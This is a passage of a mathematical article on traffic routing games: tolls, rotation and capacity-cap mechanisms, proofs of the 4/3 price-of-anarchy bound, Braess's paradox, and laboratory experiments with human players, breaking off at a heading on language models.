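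Shilov and colleagues then simulated a simplified network of Zurich with 188 nodes, 525 road links and 14,178 trips by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers. As the toll per kilometre rose from zero, measured inefficiency tended to rise and then fall. It peaked at about 0.00016 francs per kilometre when they added up the savings and at about 0.00022 when they looked at the worst-off group. When judged by the worst-off group, no toll they tried did better than having none.

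The simulation doesn't test marginal-cost tolls, because it charges a flat rate per kilometre, counts the payments as a cost to travellers and returns none of the money. The tolls at the peaks are also only about 0.02 centimes per kilometre. The new ratio removes the arbitrary effect of the access road, but it depends on each traveller's reservation cost, which is hard to observe. In Pigou's game, the ratio is 1.25 if drivers would give up the trip at a cost of 2, and 1.025 if they would give it up at 11.

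### Drivers on the slower roads

Even if everyone values time equally, drivers can have unequal costs at the optimum. In Pigou's game, half the drivers take twice as long as the other half, although nobody does worse than at equilibrium. In the two-road example, some drivers do. Every driver has a cost of 3.67 at equilibrium, while at the optimum drivers on the first road have a cost of 3.33 and those on the second 3.83. About 61% of drivers are therefore worse off at the optimum, but the rest gain more in total than these drivers lose.

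Linear costs limit this inequality. The marginal cost 2ax + b is between one and two times the cost ax + b. All strategies that a population uses at the optimum have the same marginal cost, so none can cost more than twice as much as another, a ratio that Pigou's game reaches.

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, propose that drivers take turns using the slower route. In their example, three drivers each travel for 5 minutes if they choose their own routes. A coordinator could get two of them there in 3 minutes and the third in 6, an average of 4. If each driver takes the slow route one day in three, all of them average 4 minutes, and the traffic is optimal every day.

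Such a rotation always exists for drivers with the same origin and destination. One way to construct it is to list the Q drivers in a row with their routes and shift the routes cyclically by one place each day. After Q days, each driver has had every route in the row once, so all drivers have used each route equally often.

A cycle of Q days may be long, but there are ways to shorten it. Suppose that 18 drivers use three routes, with 4 drivers taking 15 minutes, 6 taking 14 and 8 taking 9. The average is 12 minutes. Since 4, 6 and 8 are all even, shifting drivers by two places a day instead of one halves the cycle from 18 days to 9. Dividing the drivers into groups that each average 12 minutes shortens it further. Eight drivers can alternate between the first and third routes in a two-day cycle, since 15 and 9 average 12, and the other ten can complete their cycle in five days. Finding the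 best way to divide drivers into such groups is computationally hard in general.

Hoffmann and colleagues simulated the scheme on a standard model of Barcelona with 2,078 origin–destination pairs. They report that optimal routing saves 670 vehicle-hours a day, or 3%, although the totals in their comparison of cities imply about 490 hours, or 2%. With the halving trick applied wherever it works, the median cycle lasts 11 days, but 5% of cycles last more than 90 days and the longest lasts 777 days.

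A simpler rule gives the fastest routes each day to the drivers who have lost most so far. It works quickly, though it does not always equalise journey times perfectly. After ten days, the measure of accumulated inequality had fallen to 7% of its first-day level in Barcelona, 5% in Anaheim and 4% in Sioux Falls, but only to 16% in eastern Massachusetts.

Rotation only evens out journey times among people making the same trip. In Barcelona, 17.5% of origin–destination pairs have a longer average journey at the optimum than at equilibrium, and no rotation within the pair can change that. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest looking for the best flow that makes no pair worse off, but leave the computation to future work. Drivers also have to comply on days when switching routes would save them time. That is a lot to ask for a gain of 2 or 3%, though in Barcelona the sacrifice is usually small, because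 the slowest and fastest routes differ by less than a minute for 80% of pairs.

### Raising costs without collecting money

A coordination mechanism changes drivers' choices by making some roads slower at certain loads, for example with speed limits or controlled access. The extra delay raises no money, so it counts in the social cost. The designer has to fix the rules before knowing the demand. The "engineered" price of anarchy measures how well the mechanism works. It is the equilibrium cost with the slower roads divided by the optimal cost with the original ones, at the demand where this ratio is largest.

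On parallel roads, raising the cost functions can reduce the equilibrium cost only if the new functions have a jump. If they are continuous, all roads in use have equal costs at the new equilibrium. Unless the loads are unchanged, some road carries more traffic than before. Its cost is now at least the common cost at the old equilibrium, and so is the cost of every other road in use.

In Pigou's game, the jump can make the equilibrium optimal at every demand. This happens if the narrow road's cost stays at x up to a load of 1/2 and is infinite beyond that. The first 1/2 of traffic then takes the narrow road, and any further traffic takes the wide one. Drivers on the wide road have a higher cost than those on the narrow one but cannot gain by switching, because the slightest extra load triggers the jump. Nobody incurs the infinite cost. Access control can imitate the jump by limiting how many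 cars enter the road per minute, so that a queue builds up if more arrive.

Christodoulou and colleagues proved in 2012 that such caps can bring the engineered price of anarchy strictly below 4/3 for any number of parallel roads with linear costs, and to 5/4 for two roads. At high demand, however, the cap keeps traffic off a road that the optimum would fill further. Their better mechanism for two roads raises the cost only over a middle range of loads, to the level it would reach at the top of that range, as a speed limit that applies only at those loads would. Its engineered price of anarchy lies between 1.191 and 1.192, and no mechanism whose costs never fall with load can do better. The proofs depend on the roads being parallel.

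Later work gives the designer a forecast of demand, which may be wrong. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) study parallel roads with linear costs in *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*. Their mechanism leaves each road's cost unchanged up to its optimal load at the predicted demand. Beyond that load, the cost jumps to at least the cost of the slowest road used at the optimum. The equilibrium is optimal if the prediction is right and costs at most twice the optimum if it is wrong. No mechanism that is optimal for correct predictions can guarantee a factor below 2 for wrong ones.

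*Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to general networks. The designer picks a number β between 1 and 2 that expresses confidence in the prediction, and finds the equilibrium for costs of βax + b at the predicted demand. Each resource's load in that equilibrium becomes its threshold. The resource keeps its cost of ax + b up to the threshold, and above it the cost is βax + b. With β = 1 the costs don't change. If β = 2, the raised cost is the marginal cost, so the thresholds are the optimal loads for the predicted demand. In Pigou's game with a predicted demand of 1, the narrow road then has cost x up to a load of 1/2 and 2x above it. When the drivers are split evenly, a driver who moved from the wide road to the narrow one would still face a cost of 1.

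For linear costs, they prove three upper bounds on the ratio to the optimal cost:

| β | Right prediction, intended equilibrium: 4/((4 − β)β) | Wrong prediction, equilibrium of lowest potential: 2β | Any prediction, worst equilibrium: 4/(4 − β²) up to β = √2, then β² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 1.19 | 2.4 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The bound in the last column covers every equilibrium and is never larger than the one before it, so it is the more useful guarantee for linear costs. The first bound applies only to the equilibrium the designer intended. Jumps in cost can create other equilibria, and drivers might settle on one of those even when the prediction is right. Christodoulou and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid, because in general networks a mechanism that makes every equilibrium optimal when predictions are correct can perform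 arbitrarily badly when they are wrong.

If a mechanism has an optimal equilibrium whenever the prediction is exactly right, even an arbitrarily small error can bring back the original price of anarchy, which is 4/3 for linear costs. Networks with a single origin and destination are an exception, and the 2026 paper has a positive result for them. This exception does not cover city traffic, which has thousands of origin–destination pairs and is never forecast exactly.

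## The price of anarchy and the proof of the 4/3 bound

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, with linear costs, the social cost of a Wardrop equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimal social cost. The theorem holds for any number of resources and populations and for any demands. Tolls, rotations and caps can therefore reduce the social cost of an equilibrium by at most a quarter. The 4/3 bound cannot be lowered, because Pigou's two-road example reaches it.

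Coordination can therefore save at most a quarter of the equilibrium cost. If a city's commuters spend 100,000 hours a day at equilibrium on roads with linear costs, rerouting the same trips cannot bring the total below 75,000. The limit applies only to the total, so individual drivers can save more than a quarter, as half of Pigou's drivers do.

Roughgarden and Tardos compare the price of anarchy with the worst-case ratios used for approximation algorithms, which lack computing power, and online algorithms, which have to act before they have all the information. The price of anarchy measures the effect of a lack of coordination. The bound also matters for players who are still learning, since Sakos notes that some learning rules lead to Wardrop equilibria on average.

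A related measure, the price of stability, is the social cost of the best equilibrium divided by that of the optimum. It measures the loss that remains when a planner can choose any equilibrium. In the atomic version of Pigou's game with two players, the equilibria cost 4 and 3 and the optimum costs 3, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the price of stability is 1. In a non-atomic game, all equilibria have the same social cost, so a planner cannot reduce the cost by choosing among them and, as Roughgarden points out in the 2007 chapter, the two measures coincide.

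### The short proof

The original proof takes several pages. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, reduced it to a few lines. Let f be an equilibrium with loads x, and let g be any other feasible flow, with loads y. By the variational inequality, g costs at least as much as f when costs stay frozen at their equilibrium values:

C(f) = Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · xₑ ≤ Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ.

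The right-hand side is not the real cost of g, because it combines the loads of g with the costs of f. The real cost is C(g) = Σₑ cₑ(yₑ) · yₑ, so

Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ = C(g) + Σₑ (cₑ(xₑ) − cₑ(yₑ)) · yₑ.

The last sum is the error from using frozen costs. The key step is to show that on each resource this error is at most a quarter of the resource's equilibrium cost:

(c(x) − c(y)) · y ≤ ¼ · c(x) · x.

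If y is at least x, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the inequality holds. For y below x, Correa and colleagues later gave a proof by picture, in which the cost of the resource is a line that starts at height b and rises to height c(x) at load x.

- The large rectangle with corners at the origin and at the point (x, c(x)) has area c(x) · x, which is what the resource contributes to the equilibrium cost.
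- The part of this rectangle above the cost line is a right-angled triangle. Its width is x and its height is c(x) − b, so it fills at most half of the large rectangle.
- The error (c(x) − c(y)) · y is the area of a small rectangle inside the triangle. One of its corners is at the triangle's right angle, and the opposite corner is on the cost line.

The small rectangle fills at most half of the triangle. The rest of the triangle consists of two smaller triangles of the same shape, scaled down by factors of y/x and 1 − y/x. Their areas are the squares of these factors times the area of the whole triangle. Two numbers that add up to 1 have squares that add up to at least 1/2, so the smaller triangles cover at least half of the whole one. Since the whole triangle fills at most half of the large rectangle, the small rectangle fills at most a quarter of the large one.

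The algebra is just as short. For c(x) = ax + b,

(c(x) − c(y)) · y = a(x − y)y = ax²/4 − a(y − x/2)² ≤ ax²/4 ≤ ¼(ax + b)x.

Adding up over all resources gives

C(f) ≤ C(g) + ¼ · C(f),

and therefore ¾ · C(f) ≤ C(g). This holds for every feasible flow g, including the optimum, which proves the theorem.

In Pigou's game, with costs frozen at their equilibrium values, the even split costs 1, the same as the equilibrium. Its real cost is 3/4. The difference is (1 − 1/2) · 1/2 = 1/4 on the narrow road and zero on the wide one, whose cost never changes. Since 1 = 3/4 + 1/4, every inequality in the proof is an equality here.

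Most games are far from this extreme. For the two roads with costs 2x + 1 and y + 2 and a demand of 3, the equilibrium loads are 4/3 and 5/3 and the optimal loads are 7/6 and 11/6. The error is 2 · (1/6) · (7/6) = 14/36 on the first road and −(1/6) · (11/6) = −11/36 on the second. The total is 1/12, which equals the difference between the equilibrium cost of 11 and the optimal cost of 131/12. The proof bounds the error by 11/4, which is 33 times as much.

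The algebra also reveals what a game needs in order to reach 4/3. On every resource that players use at equilibrium, unless it is free, the fixed cost b must be zero and the optimum must halve the load. Any other resource that the optimum uses must have a constant cost. All games that reach the bound therefore resemble Pigou's. The middle of the algebra contains a slightly stronger result,

C(f) ≤ C(g) + ¼ · Σₑ aₑxₑ²,

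in which the fixed costs have dropped out of the error, so the bound improves when fixed costs are a large part of the total.

### The original proof

The potential already gives a weaker bound. The potential counts the congestion part of each cost at half its value, so the social cost is between one and two times the potential. Since the equilibrium minimises the potential, the optimum g satisfies

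C(f) ≤ 2Φ(f) ≤ 2Φ(g) ≤ 2C(g).

Roughgarden and Tardos knew of no earlier proof of even this factor of 2. The factor is too large because the inequalities at the two ends of the chain cannot both be equalities unless all costs are zero. The left one is an equality only when there are no fixed costs, and the right one only when fixed costs are all that contribute. In Pigou's game, the four quantities in the chain are 1, 1, 5/4 and 3/2.

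To get down to 4/3, Roughgarden and Tardos built up the optimal flow in two stages. They started from the fact that half of an equilibrium flow is optimal for half the demand. This half flow has loads x/2 and costs

C(f/2) = Σₑ (aₑxₑ²/4 + bₑxₑ/2) ≥ ¼ · C(f).

The other half of the demand still has to travel. At the half flow, the marginal cost of each resource equals its cost at the full equilibrium, so sending a little more of population i along any strategy adds at least Lᵢ per unit of traffic. Marginal costs rise with load, which means that later traffic is no cheaper to add. The optimum may route the first half of the traffic differently from the half flow, but Roughgarden and Tardos proved that rerouting cannot avoid this cost. The missing demand is dᵢ/2 for each population, so it adds at least

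Σᵢ Lᵢ · dᵢ/2 = ½ · C(f).

In Pigou's game, the half flow puts 1/2 unit on the narrow road, at a cost of 1/4. The remaining 1/2 unit goes on the wide road and costs 1/2, so the total is 3/4, as before.

The original proof gives the same stronger inequality as the short one if the cost of the half flow is left exact instead of being rounded down to a quarter of the equilibrium cost. The short proof is easier to generalise. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, explains that the original method fails even for quadratic costs, because no single factor can be used to shrink every equilibrium to an optimal flow. Roughgarden instead shrinks the load on each resource by its own factor. The result need not be a flow, since the traffic entering a junction may differ from the traffic leaving it, but it is good enough for the cost comparison.

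### Why the worst saving is a quarter

A newer proof makes the number 1/4 easier to understand. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) mainly studies drivers who accept routes slightly slower than the fastest, but its method also yields the classical bound.

Suppose that a planner moves some drivers off congested roads. Costs on those roads fall, but only the drivers who stay there benefit. The drivers who leave gain nothing, because at equilibrium no other route was cheaper than the one they had. To lower a linear cost by some fraction t, the planner has to remove at least a fraction t of the traffic, and more if part of the cost is fixed. At most a fraction 1 − t of the drivers then remain to enjoy a saving of t each, so the overall saving is at most

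t(1 − t),

which is never more than 1/4.

In a general network, t is the fraction by which the equilibrium flow would become cheaper if everyone kept their route but each resource had the cost it has under the new flow. Cheng and Jiang average over resources, weighting each by its equilibrium cost, and prove that

C(g)/C(f) ≥ 1 − t + t²

whenever t is positive. (If it is not, g costs at least as much as f.) In Pigou's game t is 1/2, and the right-hand side is 3/4. In the two-road example, the equilibrium flow would cost 10.83 instead of 11 if each road had the cost it has at the optimum, so t is only about 0.015. The inequality then limits the ratio of equilibrium to optimum to about 1.015, much closer to the true value of 1.008 than 4/3 is.

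### Why two parallel roads are the worst case

The worst-case ratio is no higher in a large network than on two roads like Pigou's, even though traffic from one suburb can hold up traffic from another and a bad choice at one junction can cause trouble at the next. This is true for linear costs and for any other class of costs that includes the constant ones.

To prove this, Roughgarden's 2007 chapter uses a number called the Pigou bound. Take any cost function c from the class and build a two-road game around it. The narrow road has cost c, the demand is r, and the wide road has a constant cost of c(r). It is an equilibrium for everyone to take the narrow road, at a total cost of r · c(r). If only y of the traffic stays on it, the total cost is y · c(y) + (r − y) · c(r). The Pigou bound α of the class is the largest possible value (strictly, the least upper bound) of the ratio

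r · c(r) / (y · c(y) + (r − y) · c(r))

over all functions c in the class, all demands r and all y between 0 and r. For a linear cost, the denominator is ar² + br − ay(r − y). It is smallest at y = r/2, where it equals ¾ar² + br. The ratio is then largest when b = 0, which gives α = 4/3.

If the class includes all constant costs, these two-road games belong to the class of games in question, so the price of anarchy is at least α. The surprising part is that it is also at most α in every network. Let x be the load on some resource at equilibrium and y its load under another feasible flow g. By the definition of α,

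y · c(y) + (x − y) · c(x) ≥ x · c(x)/α.

This is also true when y is larger than x, because costs never fall with load. Adding up over all resources gives

C(g) + Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · (xₑ − yₑ) ≥ C(f)/α.

The variational inequality implies that the sum on the left is at most zero. So C(g) ≥ C(f)/α, and the cost of the equilibrium is at most α times that of the optimum.

The proof treats each resource as the narrow road of its own two-road game, with demand equal to the resource's equilibrium load and an imaginary wide road as the alternative. In a real network, traffic that leaves a resource must move to others, possibly several. The variational inequality guarantees that, at equilibrium costs, these alternatives cost at least as much in total as the imaginary wide roads. The proof does not otherwise depend on the network's shape.

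Roughgarden's 2002 paper, which first established the result, also required x · c(x) to be convex. Correa and colleagues removed this condition. They used β, the largest fraction of a resource's equilibrium cost that the frozen-cost error can reach. In general α = 1/(1 − β), and for linear costs β is 1/4.

When a class of cost functions contains no constants, two roads may not be enough to reach the worst case, but many parallel roads can replace one constant-cost road. Suppose the demand is 1, the narrow road costs x, and there are k wide roads, each costing 1 + x. At equilibrium everyone still takes the narrow road, at a cost of 1. If k is large, a planner can spread the diverted traffic so thinly that each wide road costs little more than 1. The ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost is 4(k + 1)/(3k + 4), which is 1.14 for one wide road, 1.29 for ten and 1.33 for a hundred.

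Roughgarden also considered classes in which the fixed part of the cost cannot take every value, such as one whose only function is 1 + x. Parallel roads are then not enough to reach the bound, and the worst cases consist of parallel routes with several roads in a row. This construction also fails if no cost in the class has a fixed part. For example, with costs of the form ax, the formula for α still gives 4/3, although every equilibrium is optimal.

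The network's shape does not affect the worst-case ratio over all costs and demands, but any particular network can have a much lower ratio. This result is also specific to this model. Roughgarden mentions several variants in which larger networks are worse than parallel roads, including games where each player controls a noticeable share of the traffic and games where the social cost is the longest travel time instead of the total.

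### Steeper costs

The Pigou bound reduces the price of anarchy for any class of costs to a calculation about two roads. For polynomials with non-negative coefficients and degree at most p, only the highest power matters for the worst case. A road with cost x² + x, for example, is equivalent to a road with cost x² followed by one with cost x, so one can replace every road with a chain of roads whose costs each have a single term. Terms with higher powers give higher ratios.

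The worst case is therefore Pigou's game with xᵖ in place of x. At equilibrium all drivers take the narrow road and the social cost is 1. The marginal cost of the narrow road is (p + 1)xᵖ, which equals the wide road's cost of 1 when x = (p + 1)^(−1/p). With this load, the social cost is

1 − p · (p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p),

and the price of anarchy is 1 divided by this number.

| Degree p | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Optimal cost | Price of anarchy |
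|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.528 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.465 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

The value for degree 4 applies to the cost functions that transport engineers usually use. For large p, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to p/ln p. The simple argument from the potential gives a somewhat loose upper bound of p + 1.

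Steep costs make equilibria worse because a planner can achieve more by moving fewer drivers. With a linear cost, removing 10% of the traffic lowers the cost by at most 10%. With x⁴, it lowers the cost by 34%, and the 90% of drivers who stay all benefit. When the narrow road's cost is x¹⁰⁰, the planner moves only 4.5% of drivers to the wide road, and the narrow road's cost falls from 1 to 1/101. As the exponent increases, the optimal cost approaches zero while the equilibrium cost stays at 1, so no finite bound on the price of anarchy holds for all non-decreasing costs.

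Correa and colleagues found that the 4/3 bound also holds for every concave cost, one that rises more and more slowly with load. It holds because removing a given fraction of the traffic lowers such a cost by at most the same fraction, as with a linear cost.

The same method works for queues. In a standard model of a communication link with capacity u, the average delay is 1/(u − x), which becomes infinite as the load approaches capacity. Roughgarden calculated the price of anarchy for networks in which the total traffic R is less than the capacity u of the smallest link:

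½ · (1 + √(u/(u − R))).

This is 1.21 when the traffic is 50% of the smallest capacity, 2.08 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%. Selfish routing does little harm in a lightly loaded network of this kind, but the harm can grow without limit as the spare capacity runs out.

### Comparisons with extra demand

The ratio can be arbitrarily large for general costs, but Roughgarden and Tardos proved that for any continuous, non-decreasing costs, an equilibrium costs no more than the optimum for the same network with twice the demand. With linear costs, the same bound holds with 5/4 times the demand. Correa and colleagues credit the routing version of the linear-cost result to an unpublished manuscript by Deeparnab Chakrabarty and prove it for congestion games in general.

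Their proof reuses the quarter bound, which holds for any loads y, even if they belong to a flow with a different demand. Let h be an optimal flow for 5/4 of the demand, with loads y. Scaling it down by 4/5 gives a feasible flow for the original demand, so by the variational inequality

Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ ≥ 5/4 · C(f).

By the quarter bound, the left-hand side is at most C(h) + ¼ · C(f). Subtracting ¼ · C(f) from both sides gives C(h) ≥ C(f). In Pigou's game with a demand of 5/4, the planner puts 1/2 on the narrow road and 3/4 on the wide one, for a total cost of 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. This equals the equilibrium cost for a demand of 1, so the factor 5/4 cannot be smaller.

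For other classes of costs, the same argument works with 1 + β in place of 5/4. The factor is 1.38 for quadratic costs, 1.47 for cubic and 1.53 for degree 4. It never exceeds 2, because the error (c(x) − c(y)) · y is at most the equilibrium cost c(x) · x of the resource. This gives a short proof of the result for twice the demand. For general costs and smaller increases in demand, the equilibrium costs at most 1/γ times as much as the optimum for 1 + γ times the demand. For example, it costs at most twice as much as the optimum for 50% more traffic.

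For links with queueing delays, Roughgarden notes that the result implies that doubling every capacity helps selfish traffic at least as much as optimal routing would. A doubled link with load x has a delay of 1/(2u − x), which is half the delay of the original link with load x/2. The equilibrium on the doubled links therefore carries twice the traffic, at half the delay, of the equilibrium for half the demand on the original links, so the two have the same total cost. By the theorem, that cost is no more than the cost of routing the full demand optimally on the original links. An operator who cannot control routes can therefore match the benefit of controlling them by building more capacity, though doubling every link may be expensive.

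## Braess's paradox, and what people and language models do when they play it

Doubling the capacity of every link helps selfish traffic in a network of queues, but adding a single road can make every journey longer. The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the first example in 1968. The usual version of Braess's paradox has linear costs and four junctions, which Roughgarden labels s, v, w and t. One unit of traffic travels from s to t by one of two routes:

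- through v, on a road that costs x and then one that costs 1
- through w, on a road that costs 1 and then one that costs x.

At equilibrium half the traffic takes each route, and every driver has a cost of 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. This split is also the optimum.

Now a planner builds a road from v to w that costs nothing at any load. It opens a third route, s → v → w → t, which uses both of the roads that cost x and neither of the roads that cost 1. The first driver to try it has a cost of only 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Suppose that a fraction z of the drivers have moved to the new route and the rest still split evenly between the old ones. Each road with cost x then carries z + (1 − z)/2 = (1 + z)/2, so the routes cost

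new route: 1 + z
either old route: (3 + z)/2.

The new route has a lower cost than the old ones by (1 − z)/2, so drivers keep switching until they are all on it, each with a cost of 2. Switching back doesn't help, because the old routes now have a cost of 2 as well.

When a fraction z of the drivers has moved to the new route, the average cost is 3/2 + z²/2, so it rises from the start. Even so, until half the traffic has moved, drivers on the new route have a lower cost than they did before the road opened. After that they are worse off than before, but they would be worse off still on an old route. The new route never costs more than an old one, whatever the other drivers do, because it replaces a road that always costs 1 with one that costs at most 1.

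Pigou's game has the same price of anarchy, 4/3, but only half of its drivers gain from the optimum, because those on the wide road still have a cost of 1. In Braess's network, the optimum would lower every driver's cost from 2 to 3/2. The planner can achieve this by closing the new road, without tolls or a rota. Closing one of Pigou's roads would leave every driver's cost at 1.

The new road lowers the potential from 5/4 at the old equilibrium to 1 at the new one, even though it raises the social cost. Adding a link can never raise the minimum of the potential, because all the old flows remain feasible.

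### How much harm a new link can do

The 4/3 theorem limits the damage. Let f be the equilibrium before some links open and h the equilibrium afterwards. Drivers could leave the new links empty, so f is still a feasible flow, and the optimum of the enlarged network costs at most C(f). By the theorem, h costs at most 4/3 of that optimum, so

C(h) ≤ 4/3 · C(f).

Adding a link to Braess's network raises the equilibrium cost from 3/2 to 2, a factor of 4/3. With linear costs, no network's equilibrium cost can rise by a larger factor, however many links are added, so closing roads can never reduce it by more than a quarter.

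If all the traffic has the same origin and destination, every driver has the same cost at equilibrium, so a new link can't raise anyone's cost by more than a third. With several populations, that limit applies only to the total cost. A new link may send heavy traffic down a road that few drivers had used and multiply the cost for those few.

For steeper costs, the same argument works with the Pigou bound in place of 4/3, which is 2.15 for polynomials of degree four. In Braess's network with x⁴ in place of x, each driver's cost rises from 17/16 to 2, a factor of 1.88, slightly below the bound.

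Roughgarden and Tardos describe a mechanical version by Cohen and Horowitz. A spring hangs from a support, a short string joins its lower end to a second, identical spring, and a weight hangs from the second spring. Two longer strings hang slack, one connecting the support to the top of the second spring and the other connecting the bottom of the first spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise.

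Before the cut, each spring carries the whole weight. Afterwards, the two long strings pull tight and each spring carries only half. Force corresponds to traffic and length to cost. Suppose each spring has length 1 under the full weight and 1/2 under half of it, the short string has almost no length, and the long strings have length 1, so they are just about to tighten. The weight then hangs 2 units below the support before the cut and 3/2 after it. Roughgarden and Tardos show that no cut can do better than this, because severing strings and springs in a system with a single weight never reduces the weight's distance from the support to less than 3/4 of the original. A similar bound limits how much removing conducting links can increase an electrical network's conductivity.

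### Which networks are immune

A series-parallel network can be built from single roads by joining networks end to end or placing them side by side with a common start and a common finish. Pigou's network is series-parallel, and so is Braess's until the road from v to w opens. Igal Milchtaich proved in 2006 that, for traffic with one origin and one destination, Braess's paradox can occur at some costs if and only if the network is not series-parallel.

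The first half has a short proof. For any two flows that send the same amount of traffic through a series-parallel network, there is a route on which every road carries traffic under the first flow, and at least as much as under the second. This follows by induction on how the network is built. If two parts are joined in parallel, at least one of them carries at least as much traffic under the first flow as under the second, and that part contains such a route. If they are joined in series, each part contains such a route, and the two together form a route through the whole network.

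Let the first flow be the equilibrium before a link opens and the second the equilibrium afterwards. Every road on the chosen route was in use before, so the route had the old equilibrium cost. None of its roads carries more traffic now, so the route costs no more than before. The new equilibrium cost is the cost of the cheapest route, so it can't be higher than the old one.

Braess's network has no such route. Each old route includes a road whose load rises from 1/2 to 1 when the new road opens, and nobody could take the third route before it opened.

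Series-parallel networks can still be inefficient, as Pigou's game shows. Few street plans are series-parallel, since one cross street between two parallel roads is enough to break the pattern. The paradox may also be common in theory. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, cite a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden about large random networks with random linear costs. As these networks grow, the probability that removing some roads would shorten journeys approaches one. Finding those roads, however, is computationally hard.

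### Experiments with people

Drivers who understood Braess's network might stay off the new road for everyone's sake. *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people do this when their earnings depend on it. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak describe the design in *Strategic Decisions in Directed Networks* (2022). In the first experiment, 108 students played in six groups of 18. A congestible road cost each driver 10 points times the number of drivers on it, the other two roads cost a fixed 210, and the new road between the routes (the "bridge") was free. Each group played 40 rounds with the bridge and 40 without, and three of the groups started with it.

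If nine players take each old route, each player's cost is 90 + 210 = 300. If all 18 take the bridge, each player's cost is 180 + 180 = 360. The bridge is still each player's best choice in every round, because it replaces a road that costs 210 with one that costs at most 180, saving at least 30 points whatever the others do.

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) later adapted the instructions for language models. Players receive 400 points a round and keep what is left after travel costs, so equilibrium earnings are 100 points without the bridge and 40 with it. The paper also lists the human players' average choices. Without the bridge, 9.02 players took one route and 8.98 the other. With it, 14.82 of the 18 took the bridge. At these average loads the mean cost with the bridge is about 337, well over half of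 the way from the equilibrium cost without the bridge (300) to the equilibrium cost with it (360).

The averages include the early rounds. Choices moved towards equilibrium in both networks but took all 40 rounds to reach it. The order in which a group played the networks made no difference. Players who had just spent 40 rounds earning more without the bridge still took it when it opened.

The second experiment gave a less clear result. It used a larger network with three original routes and two extra links, and each game lasted 80 rounds. At equilibrium all the players should have moved to the two new routes, but by the end only two-thirds had. The rest kept using the original three. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that these players may have seen that everyone would gain by staying there, or that 80 rounds were too few, but it's impossible to tell which from the players' choices alone.

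An earlier experiment in the same book changed the number of players and kept the four-node network's costs fixed. The bridge should then help a small group, hurt a medium-sized one and hardly matter to a large one:

| Players | Equilibrium cost without bridge | Equilibrium cost with bridge | Equilibrium use of bridge | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 200 | everyone | all 24 groups quickly reached equilibrium |
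| 20 | 310 | 400 | everyone | all 12 groups reached it more slowly |
| 40 | 410 | 420 | about two players | about 90% stayed off the bridge |

The groups of 20 could have doubled their earnings by staying off the bridge. With 40 players, the bridge offered no benefit and people did not use it, which rules out the idea that people are simply drawn to a new or shorter-looking route.

Gisches and Rapoport examined whether the paradox depends on what players know about congestion. They recruited 180 students in ten groups of 18 and used a network with four routes, plus two free links that created two more. With the links, everyone uses the two new routes at equilibrium, and each player's cost is 240. Without the links, it is 190. Each player received 290 points a round, so equilibrium earnings were 50 points with the links and 100 without. Earnings double partly because of the size of this allowance,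 since the cost itself falls by only 21%.

All groups played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. After each round, five groups saw everyone's choices and payoffs. In the other five, players learned only their own payoff and how many others had taken the same route. In the last ten rounds with the links, an average of 15.8 of the 18 players in the fully informed groups took the new routes, compared with 14.9 in the others.

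Over all 60 rounds, the less informed players earned more, 62.9 points a round against 56.6, because they were slower to learn the choices that made everyone worse off. They also did slightly better without the links, earning 93.5 points against 91.0. The overall tests of these differences assume that the 90 people in each condition were independent, but they played in only five groups, so the advantage is less certain than the test results indicate. The more robust finding is that players approached the equilibrium even when they couldn't see what most others were doing.

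Individual players' choices settled much less than the averages did. In one typical group, one person never changed route in either game, and four others switched almost every round. A simple learning model, in which players come to favor routes that have given them high payoffs, reproduced the average choices but not all of the variation from round to round.

### What eighteen players can show about a continuum

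When nine players are on each of the old routes, a player who switches to the other one raises their own cost from 300 to 310. If the players were a continuum, a single player's switch would leave that cost at 300.

This matters little for the main prediction. Everyone takes the bridge at a cost of 360 in both versions of the four-node game, because the bridge has the lowest cost whatever the others do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will choose the best route for themselves even when this leaves everyone worse off. It is weaker evidence that they can solve harder problems, such as finding the right split between routes when no route is always best. The larger networks test that ability better, and players were further from equilibrium in them.

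Without the bridge, the finite game and the continuum differ more. The finite game has 48,620 equilibria in which nine players take each route, one for each way of choosing the nine. It has another in which every player tosses a coin, so the splits are often uneven and the average cost is 305. The continuum has only one equilibrium load on each road. When 18 players toss coins, the number on a road typically varies by about 2 around its average of 9, but when 18,000 do, it varies by about 67 around 9,000, which is less than 1%. Some of the round-to-round variation that Rapoport and colleagues saw may therefore be due to the small size of the groups, and might disappear in a large population.

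The experiment with 10, 20 and 40 players doesn't settle this, because adding players also added traffic. A test of the continuum would have to add players and reduce each one's effect on costs in proportion, to keep total demand the same.

Rapoport and colleagues argue that reciprocity and punishment matter in two-person games but have little effect in large groups, where no one can single out another player. On this view, 18 anonymous players behave much more like a crowd than like a pair. Gisches and Rapoport are more cautious, saying that the lack of cooperation in their own experiment may be due to the size of the groups, the limited number of rounds, or both. They suggest trying smaller groups and longer games.

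### Language models in the same game

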